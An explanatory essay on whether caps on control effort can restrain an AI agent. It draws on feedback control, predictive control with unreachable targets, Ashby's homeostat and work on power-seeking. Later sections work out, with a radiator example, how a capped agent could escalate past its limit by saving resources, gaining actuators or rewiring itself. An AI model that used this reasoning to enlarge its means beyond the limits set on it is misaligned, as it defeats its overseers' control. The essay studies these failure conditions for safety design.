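# Whether limits on control effort still bind an agent that can gain new actuators or delegate to helpers

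## Feedback controllers and the idea of capping their effort

A feedback controller is a device or program that measures some quantity, compares it with a desired value, and acts to reduce the difference. Thermostats do this for temperature and cruise controls for speed. Every physical controller can exert only limited effort, since a valve opens only so far and a motor delivers only so much torque. Engineers mostly treat this limit as a nuisance, but some people who write about advanced AI hope a similar limit could serve as a safeguard. An agent whose effort is capped might be unable to change the world very much, however badly its designers chose its goals. Whether that hope is justified depends on what else the agent can do. Unlike a thermostat, a software agent with a bank account and access to other programs can buy more equipment or get other programs to help it.

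### A room with one heater

Reyes-Lúa, Zotică and colleagues, in *Systematic Design of Split Range Controllers*, model a room with two devices for heating it and two for cooling it. Keep only the hot-water heater, and the room becomes simple enough to work out by hand. The room and the outdoor air both start at 18 °C. A valve controls the flow of hot water, and its opening *u* runs from 0 (shut) to 1 (fully open). At full opening the heater eventually adds 12 °C, so once the temperature has settled

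T = T_out + 12u,

where T is the room temperature and T_out the temperature outdoors.

The temperature the occupant asks for is the reference, *r*. The error is *e* = *r* − T. The valve and the heater behind it form the actuator, through which the controller's output changes the world. The 12 °C per full opening is the gain. The size of *u* is the control effort, at least in the plainest sense.

The simplest controller opens the valve in proportion to the error, *u* = *ke*, and stops at 0 or 1 when the formula gives a number outside that range. For this heater, the tuning rule that Reyes-Lúa and colleagues use gives *k* ≈ 0.139 per degree. If the occupant sets the reference to 23 °C, the error is 5 °C and the valve opens to about 0.69. The room begins to warm after three minutes, the delay in the model, and the valve partly closes as the error shrinks. The temperature settles at about 21.1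 °C, with the valve at 0.26. It stays short of the reference because a purely proportional controller holds the valve open only while there is an error. Practical controllers add a term that sums the error over time and keeps opening the valve until no error remains. The room then reaches 23 °C at *u* = 0.42.

A much larger *k* would be a poor solution. With a three-minute delay, the controller is always responding to out-of-date temperatures, and if *k* is above roughly half an opening per degree, the room swings between too hot and too cold instead of settling. Less effort sometimes gives better control, even when safety is not a concern.

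If the occupant now asks for 31 °C, the valve opens fully, but the room warms only to 30 °C and stays there. The actuator has saturated, meaning it is at its limit and cannot respond to further error. Meanwhile, the running total of error keeps growing, a problem engineers call integral windup. A reference of 40 °C or 400 °C leads to the same 30 °C. With the outdoor air at 18 °C, the heater's reachable set, meaning all the temperatures it can eventually reach and hold, is the interval from 18 to 30 °C.

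That interval also depends on the outdoor temperature and the time allowed. When the outdoor air is at 2 °C, as in one of the simulations by Reyes-Lúa and colleagues, a fully open hot-water valve could hold the room at only 14 °C. The model's time constant is ten minutes, so thirteen minutes after the valve opens fully, the room can have reached at most about 25.6 °C.

Saturation is routine in industrial control. Skogestad (2026), in *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints*, designs the controls for a cow barn with a modest heater. On very cold days the heater may reach 100%, and the temperature then falls below 4 °C because nothing is left to control it. An aside in the same paper is more relevant to AI. In a scheme for controlling the flow from a gas well, an operator who wants maximum production may set the requested valve opening to infinity. The valve still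 opens no further than 100%, because that limit is built into the hardware and holds for any request.

### An exchange about unbounded stakes

In January 2015, a contributor named Vaniver posted a three-part series on control theory to LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. The second part, "Behavior", introduced the work of William Powers, a control engineer who turned to psychology. His 1973 book modelled human behaviour as a stack of feedback loops, each setting the references for the loops beneath it. The last part, "Control Theory Commentary", appeared on 22 January and discussed what control theory might offer people thinking about AI.

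Much of the idea's appeal was that a linear feedback controller exerts effort in proportion to the error. Vaniver recalled someone's suggestion that an AI in charge of street lighting might destroy the sun to keep the streets from being too bright, and had replied that it might also invest in some umbrellas. For a linear controller, a small excess of light calls for a small response. A maximiser has no such proportion built in. In the room example, an agent that maximises temperature leaves the valve fully open whatever the thermometer reads, while a controller with a reference of 23 °C settles with the valve at 0.42. Vaniver therefore treated controllers as a separate class from maximisers and satisficers (agents that accept any result past a threshold). But Vaniver advised conservative assumptions about an optimiser's power once it is choosing how to reduce the error, and noted that an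 actuator that looks simple, such as a cable carrying plain text to human readers, is often very complex.

The ceiling on effort came up in the comments, where a reader wondered whether control theory could ease some familiar problems with utility functions, which score outcomes by how good they are. If the scores have no upper limit, the agent's calculation of expected value may never converge. For example, if each hypothesis in an endless series is half as probable as the one before but has twice as much at stake, every hypothesis adds the same amount to the sum, which grows without end. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) gives a related formal result for an agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment. Under certain assumptions, an unbounded utility function leaves that agent's expected utility undefined, though de Blanc concedes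 that one of the assumptions may not be so plausible.

Limiting the scores restores convergence, but the reader pointed out that close to the limit, a universe with 10^18 tortured people may count as equally bad as one with any larger number. The reader also worried that an agent with a modest goal, such as building a single paperclip factory, might go on building factories in case something was wrong with the first or the agent's observations were wrong.

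Vaniver answered that a controller handles enormous stakes with an "upper bound on control effort". The error can grow without limit, but past some point the controller can't respond any more strongly. A million more tortured people than the reference allows and 10^18 more are "just as bad" only in the sense that the controller responds to both with its maximum effort. Likewise, with *k* at 0.139, the heater's valve is already fully open at an error of 7.2 °C, so the heater can do no more at 700 °C.

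Vaniver then remarked that this bound comes from the ability to affect the world, not from the capacity to care, but doubted that the difference matters much, mathematically or physically, because controllers and utility maximisers can emulate each other pretty well. For instance, a utility function that rises along an S-shaped curve and flattens towards 1 always prefers more people alive to fewer, yet rejects a coin flip between doubling humanity and ending it. Vaniver thought such a function dealt with the reader's worry about as well as a controller would. A controller can also emulate a utility maximiser. When the reader asked how a controller would choose between gambles, Vaniver replied that its designer would have to build in the probabilities and the ability to look ahead, and that comparing two gambles requires a function to score them, which would serve as a utility function.

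### Ability and caring

For a fixed set of actuators, Vaniver's doubt seems right. Suppose the room's temperature is controlled by an agent with a bounded utility function, such as U = 1/(1 + *e*²), which is 1 when the error *e* is zero and approaches 0 as the error grows. This agent opens the valve fully whether the target is 31 °C or 400 °C. An observer watching the valve settle could not tell the agent from the capped controller.

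A bound on how much an agent cares about the error still applies when the agent gains new abilities, but a bound on its existing abilities may not. Suppose the agent can add a second heater that supplies one more degree, with a penalty of 0.01 on the same scale as U. With the reference at 31 °C, the extra degree removes the last of the error and raises U from 0.5 to 1, so the bounded agent adds the heater. With the reference at 400 °C, the extra degree cuts the error from 370 to 369 and raises U by only about 4 × 10⁻⁸, so the agent does not add it. An agent that acts on the error alone has the same reason to add the heater in both cases, because some error remains and the heater would reduce it. The ceiling on the first valve does not change this.

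This is no reason to prefer bounded utility as a way to restrain an agent. The bounded agent bought the heater when one degree was enough to finish the job, and the reader's paperclip example shows how a finishable goal can still justify endless work. If another factory raises the chance of success from 99% to 99.9%, a bounded utility function counts that as an improvement, so the factory is worth building unless effort carries a penalty. Bounding utility limits how much an outcome can matter to the agent, while capping output limits what one actuator does regardless of how much the outcome matters.

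Vaniver correctly described how controllers behave when the error is huge, but was not proposing a way to restrain AI systems. Using the bound for that purpose requires assuming that the designer can set the limit low enough to be safe, that the agent cannot raise it, and that limiting output also limits consequences. Skogestad's valve meets the second condition because its physical construction fixes its limit, but feedback theory does not guarantee the same for an agent that can alter its own equipment.

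### What a cap can limit

"Effort" has so far meant amplitude, the size of the output at a given moment, with *u* capped at 1. A designer could instead limit energy over time. The heater delivers heat roughly in proportion to its opening multiplied by the duration, so an energy cap might allow the equivalent of two hours at full opening per day. (Control textbooks often add up the square of *u* instead, which penalises bursts more heavily.) Holding the room at 23 °C would use up that allowance in 4.8 hours, after which the room would drift back towards 18 °C.

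An amplitude cap limits how far the heater can move the room's temperature, but it allows full heating forever. An energy cap limits how long the heater can hold the room at that temperature, but a heater with no power limit of its own could use the whole day's allowance in ten minutes, at twelve times the normal maximum. In the model, that heats the room above 100 °C. A real room would not follow the linear formula that far, though the effect would clearly be in the same direction.

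Computation is also a kind of effort, though a thermostat uses hardly any. Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* distinguishes processes that try many options and keep the best from processes that, like a guided missile, follow one path through the world and cannot go back to try another. A chess program does both, since it cannot take back a move it has played but chooses each move by searching through many candidates. Demski regards this kind of search as the best known way to build very powerful controllers, and evaluating each candidate uses processing power. A limit on computation therefore restricts how good a plan the agent can find, but not how drastic the plan is, since "open the valve fully" takes no search. A limit on amplitude does not restrict the search. An agent that may send only one short message can still use an enormous amount of computation to choose it, and Vaniver's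 remark about plain text applies to such an agent.

Whichever quantity the designer picks, capping it is different from penalising it. Many controllers have no special rule about effort and simply trade it off against error, for example by minimising *e*² + *ρu*², where *ρ* is the weight on effort. With *ρ* = 144 and the valve's physical stop removed, the best opening is 0.54 for a reference of 31 °C, exactly 1 for 42 °C and almost 16 for 400 °C. A cap of 1 holds in all these cases, but under any fixed weight a large enough error pushes the best opening above 1. To get the same result from a penalty, the designer would have to raise *ρ* from 12 at a reference of 31 °C to 4,440 at 400 °C, and would have to know the size of the error in advance.

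The heater in Skogestad's barn is expensive to run and has a maximum output. Because of the expense, its reference temperature is a degree lower than the one at which the fan slows down to keep warmth in, so the heater starts only when slowing the fan hasn't kept the barn warm enough. The maximum limits how much heat it can ever deliver.

A hard cap is thus the stronger instrument, and it still applies to *u*, whereas the thing people care about is T. The link between them is everything else in the equation. With several actuators the settled temperature is

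T = T_out + g₁u₁ + g₂u₂ + … ,

where each g is a gain and each *u* an effort. A cap on *u*₁ limits one term of this sum, and only for a given g₁. Fit a radiator that adds 24 °C at full opening in place of 12 °C, and the same valve, still obeying the same cap, can take the room to 42 °C. Plug in an electric heater and the sum gains a term to which the cap never applied. A tenant who telephones the building manager may warm the room without touching the valve. For the cap to limit effects as well as outputs, something has to hold the gains and the list of actuators fixed, and has to count what other people and machines do at the agent's request. The difficulty is to say what could do that once the agent itself is able to change them.

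## What a capped controller does when its reference cannot be reached

Suppose first that the agent cannot change its equipment. It has one valve, one heater and a fixed rule for turning error into output. A month after the occupant asks for 31 °C, the room is still at 30 °C and the valve is still fully open. The agent does not escalate, because its rule contains no step for finding another way to heat the room.

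The running total of error does keep growing, but it has no effect on the room until somebody changes the reference.

### Integral windup

If *I* is the running total, the controller's rule is

v = *ke* + *k*ᵢ*I*,

where v is the opening the rule requests. The valve itself still stops at 0 or 1. A common tuning sets *k*ᵢ to *k* divided by the room's ten-minute time constant, or about 0.0139. Leaving out the proportional term *ke* for now, a total of 72 °C·min requests full opening.

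With the room at 30 °C and the reference at 31 °C, the total grows by 1 °C·min every minute. If it starts at 72, the surplus after an hour is 60 °C·min and the rule computes an opening of 1.83, while the valve stays at 1. The warm-up would already have pushed the total above 72, so the actual surplus would be larger.

The occupant now lowers the reference to 25 °C. The room is 5 °C too warm, so the error is −5 °C and the total falls by 5 °C·min each minute. The surplus takes 12 minutes to use up, and the heater runs at full power the whole time.

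The proportional term helps because it responds to the new error immediately. With this tuning, it happens to cancel exactly one hour's surplus. But the surplus has no upper limit, and after ten hours at 31 °C the valve would stay fully open for 108 minutes even with the proportional term.

The cap makes all unreachable references equivalent only while they are in force. A reference of 400 °C leaves a much larger surplus than one of 31 °C, because the total grows by 370 °C·min each minute. If the occupant lowers the reference to 25 °C after an hour, the controller without a proportional term keeps the valve fully open for 4,440 minutes, just over three days.

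Engineers prevent this with anti-windup schemes. The simplest stops adding to the total whenever the valve is at its limit and the error would push it further. Another subtracts from the total at a rate proportional to *v* − *u*, the gap between the requested and the actual opening. If that rate is 12 °C for each full opening of excess, the surplus at 31 °C levels off at 6 °C·min, and the valve begins to close about a minute after the change to 25 °C. These schemes began as rules of thumb, but Nikolaou and Cherukuri showed that the standard anti-windup structure follows from model predictive control, a more general method, when the objective is quadratic and the input has limits.

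Anti-windup lets the controller respond promptly once the reference changes, but it does not reduce the effort while the reference is out of reach.

### Planning towards an unreachable target

A model predictive controller contains a model of the system it controls. At each step it predicts the results of different sequences of outputs over some horizon, chooses the sequence with the lowest total cost, applies the first output, and repeats the calculation with a new measurement. Afonso and Galvão call this a receding horizon policy in *Infeasibility Handling in Constrained MPC*. The calculation includes the limits on output, so a plan for the heater never includes an opening above 1.

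When the desired value is out of reach, standard practice is to calculate the best reachable steady state (30 °C in the room) and have the controller track that instead. In *Unreachable Setpoints in Model Predictive Control*, Rawlings, Bonné and colleagues (2008) studied what happens if the controller is still penalized for distance from the original setpoint. For the room, the penalty for each minute would be (31 − T)².

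This cost never falls to zero. Every minute at 30 °C adds 1, so the total over an infinite horizon is infinite whatever the controller does, as Rawlings (2011) pointed out in *Optimizing Process Economic Performance with Model Based Control*. Infinite totals can't be used to rank plans, and de Blanc found much the same problem with unbounded utilities. The usual proof of stability also fails, because it relies on the optimal cost falling at every step. Rawlings and colleagues used a finite horizon and required each plan to end at the best steady state. For linear systems with a convex cost, they proved that the system then settles at that steady state whenever it starts at a point from which the controller can steer it there.

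A later proof by Diehl, Amrit and Rawlings rewrites the cost, and the room is simple enough to show how (ignoring the three-minute delay). Subtract the unavoidable cost of 1 per minute. Then add 2(T − 18 − 12*u*), which is proportional to the temperature drop over the next minute. Summed over a plan, the added term depends only on the first and last temperatures, so it cannot change which plan is best. The result is

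(31 − T)² − 1 + 2(T − 18 − 12*u*) = (T − 30)² + 24(1 − *u*).

The right-hand side is zero at 30 °C with the valve fully open and positive at every other state the heater can reach. A controller with a 31 °C reference therefore behaves like one with a 30 °C reference and an added penalty for leaving any of the valve's opening unused.

That charge explains what Rawlings and colleagues called a fast/slow asymmetry. If sunshine has warmed the room to 30.5 °C, a controller tracking 30 °C partly closes the valve to cool it. With 31 °C in the cost function, the controller keeps the valve fully open, so the room cools as slowly as possible. Below 30 °C, both controllers heat at full power. The controller therefore uses more effort with the unreachable reference than with its reachable substitute, but never more than the cap allows.

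A capped controller does not necessarily produce a steady output. Rawlings (2022), in *Economic Model Predictive Control*, gives a linear example with no target, only a reward that rises with the state and the input, and its best steady state has the input at its limit. But he also notes that in many nonlinear systems an oscillation has a better average than any steady state. In those systems an optimising controller may abandon a stable steady state and keep cycling, though the cap still limits the size of each swing.

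The reference may also move. Batkovic, Ali and colleagues (2021), in *Model Predictive Control with Infeasible Reference Trajectories*, considered a path that the system cannot follow exactly. Their controller minimises

Σ zₙᵀ*W*zₙ + (x_N − r_N)ᵀ*P*(x_N − r_N),

where zₙ contains the deviations of the state and the input from the reference at step n, x_N and r_N are the final planned state and its reference, and *W* and *P* are weights. They proved that the system converges to the best trajectory it can actually follow, provided that the conditions on the end of each plan are based on that trajectory. Finding it means solving a large optimisation problem in advance, which defeats the purpose of using a convenient but infeasible reference. If the end conditions use the infeasible reference instead, the system stays near the best trajectory, at a distance that depends on how far apart the two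 are. A longer horizon reduces the effect.

They simulated a two-jointed robot arm. The reference required the joints to move at a combined speed of 1 radian per second and then stop instantly, which no finite torque can achieve. The controller planned ahead ten steps of 0.03 seconds each. When its end conditions were based on the infeasible reference, the arm strayed from the best trajectory around the abrupt stop and then settled.

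This is weaker evidence about hopeless targets than it may appear, because the practical version of the theorem requires a reference that respects the system's limits and, in practice, nearly obeys its dynamics. In the room, a reference of 31 °C with the valve at 1 violates the dynamics by about 0.1 °C per minute. At 400 °C the violation is 35 °C per minute, and the theorem gives no guarantee.

### Relaxing the limits or replacing the reference

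If every plan must end at 400 °C, there is no valid plan. Rossiter and Dughman (2018) note in *The impact of the input parameterisation on the feasibility of MPC* that the control law is then undefined. The optimiser has no solution to send to the heater, so the heater does not settle at full power.

One remedy is to relax some of the constraints. Afonso and Galvão distinguish physical constraints, such as a valve's inability to open beyond 100%, from operating constraints, which the plant operator chooses and which are usually tighter. In one of their simulations, a frictionless vehicle starts at position 1.5, outside its permitted range of −0.5 to 0.5. They compare two methods that let the vehicle stay outside that range for a while. One minimises the time spent outside it, and the other penalises the violation. The first method gets the vehicle back into the range sooner.

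Those methods relax limits on the state, but Afonso and Galvão also describe a 1997 procedure that relaxes operating limits on the amplitude of the control itself, in order of priority. A cap that exists only as a software setting is an operating constraint, so a controller using this procedure could exceed it because the task was infeasible. To serve as a safeguard, the cap must be one that the procedure is not allowed to relax.

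The alternative is to keep the limits and change the reference. A reference governor is a filter placed in front of an existing controller. It passes on a modified reference that the controller can follow without breaking a constraint, often by slowing down a sudden change. Limon, Alvarado and colleagues (2008) built a similar idea into the predictive controller, which chooses an artificial reference along with its outputs. Krupa, Köhler and colleagues (2024), in *Model predictive control for tracking using artificial references*, give the cost as

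Σ ℓ(xₙ, uₙ, xₐ, uₐ) + V_f(x_N, xₐ) + V_o(yₐ − y_r).

The first two terms penalise distance from the artificial steady state (xₐ, uₐ), along the plan and at its end. The last term penalises the gap between the artificial reference yₐ and the requested one, y_r. Only yₐ has to be reachable. The constraints do not include y_r, so changing it cannot make a feasible problem infeasible.

Suppose the horizon is five minutes and the room starts at 18 °C. Ignoring the delay, full heating gets it to about 22.7 °C in that time. A controller whose plans must end at 29 °C has no valid plan, although 29 °C is well within the heater's reach. With an artificial reference, the controller can plan to end at 22.7 °C or below, and raise that figure at later steps as the room warms. If the occupant asks for 400 °C, the artificial reference climbs to just under 30 °C and stays there. (The proof requires a small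 margin, so the valve stops slightly short of fully open.)

Krupa and colleagues state the general result that the system converges to the requested value if it is reachable, and otherwise to the reachable value that minimises V_o. The designer chooses V_o, and so decides which reachable value counts as closest. In the version that *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) applies, distance includes the input as well as the state. With the earlier weight of 144 on effort and a desired opening of zero, the closest steady state to 31 °C is only 24.5 °C.

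Rossiter and Dughman mention the objection that such a controller optimises for the wrong target, but consider it rather hypothetical when the true target is unreachable. A more practical worry is that the controller may settle farther from an unreachable target than necessary. Shead, Muske and Rossiter give examples of this in *Conditions for which MPC fails to converge to the correct target*. The standard corrections for model error and disturbances work when no limit is active, but can fail when the system comes to rest against one.

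### Two controllers in conflict

Another controller can also put a reference out of reach. William Powers described two control systems acting on the same quantity with different references. If the references are far enough apart, both systems have large errors and maximum output over a range between them. When the outputs are about equally strong, they cancel.

The room now also has a cooler that can lower the temperature by 12 °C, as much as the heater can raise it. Both use proportional control with *k* = 0.139, so each reaches full power at an error of 7.2 °C. The heater's reference is 40 °C and the cooler's is 10 °C. Between 17.2 and 32.8 °C, both run at full power and their effects cancel, so the room stays at the outdoor temperature. If the outdoor air warms from 18 to 30 °C, the room does too, and neither device changes its output.

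The pair regains some control when the room temperature nears either end of the range between their references. If the outdoor air drops to 10 °C, the cooler's error shrinks, its output falls to about 63%, and the room settles at 14.5 °C. From outside, the pair looks like a single weak controller with a wide dead zone. Powers called its apparent target a "virtual reference level". He thought people behave this way when they want both to be agreeable and to stand up for themselves, drifting between the two and reacting only when pushed to an extreme.

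A capped agent can therefore exert a very large effort while having only a small effect on the world. Someone who watched only the thermometer would see a mild temperature and have no reason to suspect that two machines were running at full power. The balance also depends on the two machines having equal maximum output, so adding a second heater would warm the room.

### Pressure without a stopping rule

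If a controller's equipment is fixed and nothing can relax its cap, the cap bounds its response to any error, as Vaniver described. This is a real assurance for somebody deciding whether a controller that can't reach its reference is dangerous, and it holds even if the reference is poorly chosen.

But an amplitude cap never makes the controller stop. An error of 1 °C gives the controller the same signal in the last minutes of a warm-up, when more time will remove it, as it does after a month at 30 °C, when nothing will. Reaching the reference does not end the heating either, since holding the room at 23 °C keeps the valve partly open indefinitely. A daily energy cap would interrupt the heating, but the next day the controller would resume trying to reach the same unreachable temperature.

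An artificial reference comes closest to supplying the missing signal. If the model is accurate, the gap between the requested and artificial references eventually shows that the target is out of reach and by how much. The gap is about 1 °C for a request of 31 °C and 370 °C for a request of 400 °C. The standard formulation uses this gap only as a term in the cost. A designer could also use it to trigger an alarm or lower the target. Without such a rule, the error persists, and any other part of the system that responds to error keeps receiving it.

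## When persistent error leads an agent to change its means

A thermostat that has failed to reach its target temperature for a month keeps applying the same rule. It can escalate only if a second process alters it in response to the error, or if it can choose actions that alter its own equipment. The first method requires no intelligence, and a British psychiatrist built a machine that worked this way in the 1940s.

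### The homeostat

W. Ross Ashby wanted to explain how a brain, if it is a mechanism, can come to behave well in situations that nothing prepared it for. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), he describes the homeostat, a machine he built to test his answer. It has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each unit puts out a current roughly proportional to its magnet's deviation from the centre, and that current pushes on the other three magnets through coils. Before entering a coil, the current passes through two components, one that sets its direction and one that sets the fraction that gets through. With some settings, the magnets return to the centre after one is displaced, but with others a small displacement grows until the magnets swing far from the centre.

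The homeostat can change these settings with a 25-position stepping switch in each unit. Each position brings in different component values, which Ashby took from a published table of random numbers. The four switches together give 390,625 combinations. When a magnet swings about 45° from the centre, its unit's output becomes strong enough to close a relay. The switch then steps from position to position, with no prediction of which will help, until the magnet comes back.

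In one trial, a single unit fed its output back into itself. When the operator reversed the connection, the magnet swung away from the centre, and the first new switch position happened to bring it back. After a second reversal, three positions failed before a fourth worked. In another trial, the operator joined two magnets with a light glass fibre, a complication Ashby had not thought of when he designed the machine. The homeostat reached settings that were stable with the fibre on, but became unstable again when the operator removed it.

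Ashby called this property ultrastability. He compared it with an autopilot connected to the ailerons the wrong way round, which turns a small roll into a larger one and never stops doing so. A homeostat in its place would do the same only until the roll was large enough to start its switches moving.

Suppose a homeostat of this kind runs the heated room, and its switch moves whenever the error exceeds half a degree. If the valve is connected backwards, the machine will soon correct that. If the reference is 31 °C, the best setting holds the valve fully open and still leaves an error of 1 °C. The switch therefore moves off that setting, tries others that let the room go cold, returns to the best one, and repeats the cycle. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) preferred to call this process "hunt and stick" rather than "trial and error", but with an unreachable reference the machine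 never finds a setting where it can stick.

If one of the 25 positions opens the valve and also switches on an electric heater, the machine will have a second actuator and a warm room within 25 steps, although nothing in it represents heaters or what they do. Blind change can therefore take an agent past the limit of its first actuator, but only if the settings it can reach already include one with greater means. The original homeostat had no such setting, and its random settings only redirected and scaled currents it already produced.

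Animals may try their options in a more useful order. Ashby quotes the biologist Jennings on *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal that lives in a tube. When a cloud of carmine particles drifts over it, *Stentor* first carries on feeding, then bends aside, then briefly reverses the water current carrying the particles, and then contracts into its tube for about half a minute at a time. If the carmine keeps coming, it breaks its attachment and swims off to make a new tube. The animal gives up almost nothing in the early reactions, but contracting interrupts its feeding and swimming off means losing its tube. Jennings added that such changes bring relief only if some condition that can provide it exists.

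### Reorganisation

William Powers modelled his theory of learning on Ashby's idea. Powers (1989), in *Living Control Systems*, reprints a 1960 paper that he wrote with R. K. Clark and R. L. McFarland. Their hierarchy of feedback loops could cope with many different environments, but it could not "do a thing about an environment which changes its properties". They added a second system, present from birth, that monitors a few quantities vital to the organism and responds to errors in them by rewiring the hierarchy at random. The greater the error, the faster it rewires. It receives no signal to stop, but a wiring that works reduces the error, so the rewiring slows or stops.

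This matters for a capped controller because the size of the error affects its response again. The heater's valve is fully open at both 31 °C and 400 °C, but a reorganising system that makes one change per degree of error per day would try one new arrangement a day in the first case and 370 in the second. If changes come at random at a rate *ce*, where *c* is a constant and *e* is the error, and each has a probability *p* of correcting the error, the chance that the error remains after time *t* is exp(−*pcet*). With *p* at 0.01 and an error of 1 °C, that chance falls to 37% after 100 days. If no arrangement can correct the error, *p* is zero and the system keeps making changes indefinitely.

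For about twenty years Powers, by his own account, simply assumed that random rewiring would be fast enough. He later found a good reason to think so in the bacterium *E. coli*, which swims in straight lines and occasionally tumbles into a new, random direction. It tumbles sooner when the concentration of an attractant is falling and later when it is rising, so it spends more of its time swimming toward higher concentrations. *E-coli reorganization principle* (Powers, 2003) presents a computer demonstration in which the user must bring a moving dot to a target, but can only tap the space bar to pick another random direction. On average the dot travels at least half as fast as it would if the user could steer.

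*From Reorganization to Evolution and Back* (Powers, 2009) reports a larger simulation, in which 14 control systems each began by affecting all 14 joint angles of an arm. The program changed the 196 connection weights in random directions, and whether the error was growing determined when it chose a new direction. Most of the cross-connections disappeared, and each system ended up controlling its own joint. Random search can apparently be quick when the error gives some indication of progress. It would be much slower at finding a heater, because the error wouldn't fall until someone had bought the heater, delivered it and plugged it in.

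In the same essay, Powers describes how an uncorrected error spreads. If the body's stores cannot maintain its blood glucose, a higher control system registers hunger, and the person looks for food in the ways they have learned. If those fail, the food-seeking systems begin to reorganise too, and continue until the person finds a way to get food or starves. In a 2013 email about the model, Powers noted that reorganisation depends only on the presence of error, whatever the reference is. An impossible target therefore drives reorganisation just as a difficult one does.

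*Why Do We Need Computational Models of Psychological Change and Recovery* describes an experiment by Marken that fits this picture. Each bar press was as likely to lead away from the goal as towards it, and responses became more likely as progress got worse. But Powers's theory as a whole has never had many followers in psychology. *Book Review*, on the blog Slate Star Codex, finds it convincing about muscle control but doubts that anyone could prove or refute it for goals such as communism. Those doubts concern human beings, and the homeostat and the arm simulation clearly show that a machine can rewire itself in response to error.

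### Ashby's list

In his 1956 book, Ashby asked what can help a regulator that is too weak for its task. He measured weakness by variety, the number of different states a system can take. If twelve disturbances each need a different response and the regulator has only four, at least three different outcomes must remain, whichever responses it chooses. He called this the law of requisite variety. Variety and effort are separate quantities (giving a heating valve finer steps adds variety but no heat), but an agent at its effort cap has much the same options as a regulator that lacks variety. According to Ashby, reorganising a regulator of fixed capacity internally can bring it up to an absolute limit but not past it.

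One response to persistent error is to lower the standard, which Ashby thought somewhat trivial. In the room example, the occupant or the controller accepts 30 °C. Another response is to enlarge the regulator. Ashby said that nobody should forget this method but did not consider it in detail in that chapter, though he ended the book with regulators that build further regulators.

The option that interested Ashby was to look for regularities in the disturbances. Suppose one heater serves two rooms and can warm only one at a time. If both rooms may be cold at once, the task is impossible. But if the sun warms the east room in the morning and the west room in the afternoon, the rooms never need heat at the same time, and the heater can keep both warm without extra power. Ashby considered this the only hope of achieving the original standard for a regulator that can't grow. He observed that if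 every option fails, the organism dies, an outcome he called extremely common.

Of the three responses, only enlarging the regulator threatens an effort cap, and a capped agent has no general reason to prefer the other two. Which one it takes depends on what its designers have let it change. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, apply Ashby's ideas to agents that run on language models. They count tools as one way to enlarge such an agent's set of responses. They also propose two loops, a fast one that keeps the agent on its current goal and a slow one that acts when the fast one keeps failing. The slow loop may restate the goal, break it into parts or refer it to a human overseer. Wang and colleagues present this as Ashby's ultrastability, but the homeostat's limit stayed at about 45° while its connections changed. Their slow loop changes the goal, which is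 closer to lowering the standard than to enlarging the regulator.

### Saving up for a radiator

An agent that plans can deliberately expand its means. To do this, it needs a model of how its actions affect its own equipment. The predictive controllers described so far model only the valve and the room.

Suppose such an agent controls the heater with a reference of 31 °C and pays for hot water from a fixed monthly allowance that just covers keeping the valve fully open. If it keeps the valve fully open, the room stays at 30 °C and the error is 1 °C every month. It could instead set the valve to 0.83, keep the room at 28 °C and save a sixth of the allowance. After five months, it can use the savings to buy a larger radiator that adds 13 °C at full opening for the same running cost, which permanently eliminates the error.

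The agent multiplies the error of each later month by a further discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, so a δ close to 1 means a patient agent. Carrying on costs

1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ).

Saving for *k* months with an error of 3 °C costs 3(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ). Saving is cheaper when 3(1 − δᵏ) is less than 1, that is, when

δᵏ > 2/3.

For *k* = 5, δ must exceed about 0.92. At that threshold, an agent weights an error one year away about 38% as much as an error now, so it doesn't need to be extremely patient.

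The valve never goes above 1 in this plan. During the five months of saving, the agent uses less effort than if it had carried on, and anybody who watched only the valve would think the agent had reduced its effort. The cap limits each action but does not forbid a series of permitted actions that leaves the agent with a stronger heater.

The condition has a more general form. If the error is *a* when the agent carries on, *b* while it is acquiring the new equipment and *c* afterwards, the agent escalates when

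δᵏ > (*b* − *a*)/(*b* − *c*).

With a reference of 400 °C, the three errors are 370, 372 and 369 °C. The threshold is again 2/3, because the distance to the target cancels out and leaves only the sacrifice and the improvement. One radiator eliminates the error when the reference is 31 °C, but at 400 °C the agent still has an error of 369 °C, and another radiator on the same terms passes the same test.

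An agent can also escalate when its reference is reachable. Suppose the occupant asks for 29 °C and draughts cause an average error of ε. Better window seals would reduce the error to 0, but getting them would mean five months at 26 °C, an error of 3. The agent buys the seals when δᵏ > 1 − ε/3. For any ε above zero, some δ below 1 satisfies this condition.

| Situation, with *k* = 5 | δ⁵ must exceed | δ must exceed |
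|---|---|---|
| Reference of 31 °C, as above | 0.667 | 0.922 |
| The same, with the error squared | 0.889 | 0.977 |
| Radiator costs six times as much, so the valve stays shut while the agent saves | 0.923 | 0.984 |
| Radiator has a one in ten chance of working | 0.952 | 0.990 |
| Reachable reference, ε = 0.1 °C | 0.967 | 0.993 |
| Reachable reference, ε = 0.01 °C | 0.997 | 0.9993 |

Economists have long studied plans like this. Their turnpike theory describes how certain paths of accumulation tend to be optimal, and *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) cites it as a forerunner of its own work on instrumental goals, which are goals worth pursuing because they help with many others. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some support for counting money, energy and computing power as instrumental goals, but warns that the argument relies on considerable idealisation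 when it treats these resources as useful for any end.

As in the room example, how an agent gains power depends on its patience. In one example from *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the action that gains the agent more power changes depending on whether δ is near 0 or near 1. Turner and colleagues conjectured that when δ is near 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a sceptical review, replies that resisting shutdown leads to catastrophe only if the agent thinks it must completely disempower humanity to prevent shutdown. The radiator example also supports only a limited conclusion. A capped agent may have a reason to enlarge its means, but if it is one degree short, it has a reason to enlarge them only enough to gain that degree.

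### Removing the conditions one at a time

A planning agent escalates if it can change its means, looks far enough ahead, has the resources to acquire new ones, has some error left to remove and has no rule that makes it stop. A designer might intervene on any of these conditions.

If nobody can replace the radiator, *c* equals *a* and the threshold is 1, which no amount of patience can reach. The agent is then in the same position as the thermostat. Preventing replacement is the most secure of the interventions, and it also works against blind change, provided that no untried setting gives access to a larger actuator.

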